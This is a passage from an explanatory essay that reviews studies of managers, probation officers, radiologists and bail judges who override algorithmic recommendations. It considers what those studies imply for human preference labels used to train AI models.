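Managers who overrule a hiring test are in much the same position as planners. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that hired for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. Half of the workers who left did so within 99 days, so the firms wanted people who would stay. The firms introduced a test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they preferred. Workers hired after that stayed about 25% longer.

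Hoffman and colleagues then compared 445 managers by how often they made exceptions, such as hiring an applicant rated yellow while one rated green went unhired. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, their hires stayed in the job for 6% to 7% less time.

The firms didn't randomly decide who could make exceptions, so some of these managers may have had weaker green applicants. To check, Hoffman and colleagues looked at applicants whom managers had passed over and then hired in a later month. Green applicants in this position stayed about 14% longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them. The managers might also have cared more about how productive workers were than how long they stayed. But where the researchers had figures for output per hour, they found no evidence that exceptions raised it.

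Probation officers also overrule risk scores. *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) examined 259,571 people under federal supervision in the United States after a conviction. A 15-item assessment placed each person in one of four risk levels, and officers changed the level for 10.6% of them, nearly always upwards.

Cohen and colleagues measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that someone who was later rearrested had a higher risk level than someone who wasn't, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. When officers changed people's risk levels, the AUC for those people fell from 0.67 to 0.56. Officers' most common reason for discretionary changes was substance abuse, which the assessment already covers. Officers may have counted it twice, as some planners did with the weather.

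Closer supervision might have prevented some arrests, which would make a justified override look mistaken. Cohen and colleagues reply that the overall rearrest rate was the same under the old and new levels, but the rate could not have differed because both sets of levels covered the same people. The fall in accuracy is therefore weaker evidence of bad judgement than it first appears.

Larger changes reduced accuracy more, the opposite of the pattern in sales forecasts. Under a policy on sex offences, officers moved about 90% of the low-risk people they overrode straight to the highest level, and the AUC for everyone overridden under the policy fell from 0.66 to 0.51. Discretionary changes were usually one level, and the AUC for people overridden that way fell only from 0.67 to 0.63. Officers could make the largest changes simply because a person belonged to the category the policy covered.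 A developer therefore shouldn't assume that large edits are reliable without knowing why people make them.

### Radiologists who saw the AI's predictions

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays. The radiologists saw the image alone, with an AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. Most of the conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers scored the assessments against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

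The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participating radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's, but didn't make them more accurate on average. The predictions helped when they showed high confidence that a condition was absent and hurt when they were uncertain. The clinical history, which the AI didn't have, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%. Like good planners, the radiologists could use information the AI lacked, but they had trouble combining it with the AI's predictions.

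Part of the trouble was that the radiologist and the AI looked at the same image. Suppose one patient in five has a condition, and a shadow on the X-ray raises the chance to 50%. If the AI's prediction of 50% is based only on that shadow, it gives the radiologist no new information. A radiologist who treats the prediction as independent evidence will go up to 80%. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that radiologists did treat it as independent but gave it only about a quarter of its proper weight. In this example, they would estimate 59%, which is still too high.

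Evidence from outside forecasting therefore supports the general claim that when a machine is more accurate than its reviewers, letting them revise its output tends to make the result worse, often because of double counting. It gives much less support to the more specific patterns in sales records, such as the advantage of large adjustments over small ones.

### When disagreement is not an error

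A sales forecast is right or wrong regardless of what the planner wanted. But when someone prefers the plainer of two birthday poems, there may be no fact beyond that preference for them to get wrong. If all feedback were like this, calling a label "wrong-sided" would be meaningless, and we could learn little about feedback from the forecasting record.

However, most judgements mix values with beliefs, and researchers can sometimes separate the two. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) did this in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of bail judges in a large American city who could overrule an algorithm's recommendation on whether to release each defendant before trial. A judge who releases more people than the algorithm recommends may just be willing to accept more risk, which is a difference in values, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the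 judge's own release rate.

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of them miss court or are rearrested. If only 14 of the 80 defendants the algorithm rated safest would have missed court or been rearrested, the judge's leniency can't explain the difference, because both groups are the same size. The researchers couldn't observe what detained defendants would have done, so they estimated it using the nearly random assignment of cases to judges.

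By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and nearly 70% did no better than chance. The other 10% beat the algorithm, apparently because they made better use of information it lacked. On average, overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. Much of the apparent difference in values was therefore error, although this comparison depends on the legal requirement that these judges consider only the risk of misconduct.

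A developer can test whether a preference depends on a mistake, even though nobody has set a single legal goal for an AI's answers. If a rater prefers an answer but changes their mind after learning that its main statistic is invented, the first label was wrong by the rater's own standards. Dandekar and colleagues found that raters' beliefs affect their preferences.

Even a sincere label may be a poor guide to what other people want. If 70 of 100 raters like jokes in a reply and 30 don't, nobody has made an error, but a model that always jokes will annoy the 30. Fernandes and colleagues point out that a single feedback function may not capture such disagreement. Research on forecasting doesn't help with this, because sales figures are the same for everybody. The objection therefore holds for pure matters of taste, but not for advice, explanations and summaries, where people's preferences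 depend partly on what they believe to be true.

### Choosing an answer and naming an amount

Planners who raised a forecast had to decide how many units to add, and they typically added too many. Annotators only have to pick the better of two answers, which seems easier. Fernandes and colleagues report that people find it hard to reduce a complex text to a single score and that rankings tend to be easier to collect, but that doesn't necessarily make rankings more accurate.

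Planners also made many mistakes in choosing whether to move a forecast higher or lower, which is a comparison rather than an estimate of an amount. About a third of the manufacturers' adjustments were in the wrong direction, though some of these were bad luck, since sales vary unpredictably.

The main radiology results don't depend on the exact probabilities the radiologists gave. Some people may use high numbers more freely than others, but the main results stayed the same when Agarwal and colleagues used only the order in which each radiologist had ranked the cases. Vaccaro and colleagues also found losses when people chose among fixed options, although those tasks differed from creative tasks in many other ways.

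The finding that people overshoot when they correct forecasts doesn't apply to an individual preference label, because the label doesn't specify an amount, though people can still get the direction wrong. Overshooting can occur later, when a developer turns many choices into scores and decides how strongly to optimise them, but that error is the developer's. People can also overshoot when they edit a draft. Someone who finds it too formal can rewrite it so casually that it is just as unsuitable as before.

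### Chosen and assigned corrections

Planners choose which forecasts to change, whereas developers usually assign items to annotators. Annotators therefore can't go looking for something to change in order to appear useful, which removes one source of harm. But they also can't pick out the items that need correcting, which planners were fairly good at doing with forecasts.

Assigning the cases doesn't solve the problem by itself. Agarwal and colleagues chose which patients the radiologists assessed, and the AI's predictions still didn't improve the radiologists' assessments on average.

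Assigned labels could even be less accurate than voluntary ones from the same people. A rater might know enough about 30 of 100 comparisons to be right 90% of the time, and have to guess on the other 70. They would get about 27 right from knowledge and 35 by luck, or 62%. If they could skip the 70, their labels would be 90% accurate. An option to declare a tie wouldn't achieve this, because a tie means that two answers are equally good, not that the rater can't tell which is better. Raters would also need to recognise the limits of their knowledge, which many of the judges and managers apparently didn't.

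Someone other than the rater can instead choose which cases the rater judges. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested this in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), using online fact-checking, a task fairly close to judging an AI's answers. People gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement, and they made less effort when the AI seemed sure. The best policy let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and sent the uncertain ones to people. Under this policy, showing people the AI's prediction had almost no further benefit.

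The finding that people intervene too often therefore doesn't carry over to assigned preference labels. It is still a reasonable concern for users' edits and thumbs-up clicks, because users, like planners, choose when to respond. Results from one kind of feedback may not hold for the other, even when the same model wrote the answers.

### Up, down and the direction of bias

The contrast between planners' increases and cuts can't apply directly to text, because a sentence has no "up" or "down". Researchers can define a direction by choosing a feature, such as length, confidence or agreement with the user, and several have found that labels lean one way on these features. But they could not have predicted which way from the sales records.

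People's reasons for correcting predictions differ between fields. A planner who raises a sales forecast is often being hopeful, whereas a probation officer who raises a risk level is being cautious. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* (Orton, Hogan and Wormith, 2021) covered 40,539 people in Ontario. In that study, 94.1% of overrides were upward, and the adjusted levels generally predicted reoffending less well. But in a smaller Canadian study by Guay and Parent (2018), described by Cohen and colleagues, 144 of 237 overrides were downward, and accuracy also fell.

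The direction of a reviewer's corrections may depend on which mistake would hurt the reviewer more. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Albright's explanation is that recommendations change the consequences of a decision for the judge. A judge who can point to the algorithm may, for instance, expect less blame if a release goes wrong.

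This objection therefore leaves the general idea of a shared bias intact, but not the rule that cuts are more reliable than increases. A developer has to look at raters' incentives to predict which way they will lean. For example, raters who are scored on how often they agree with one another have a reason to choose the answer they expect others to pick, even when they notice a mistake in it.
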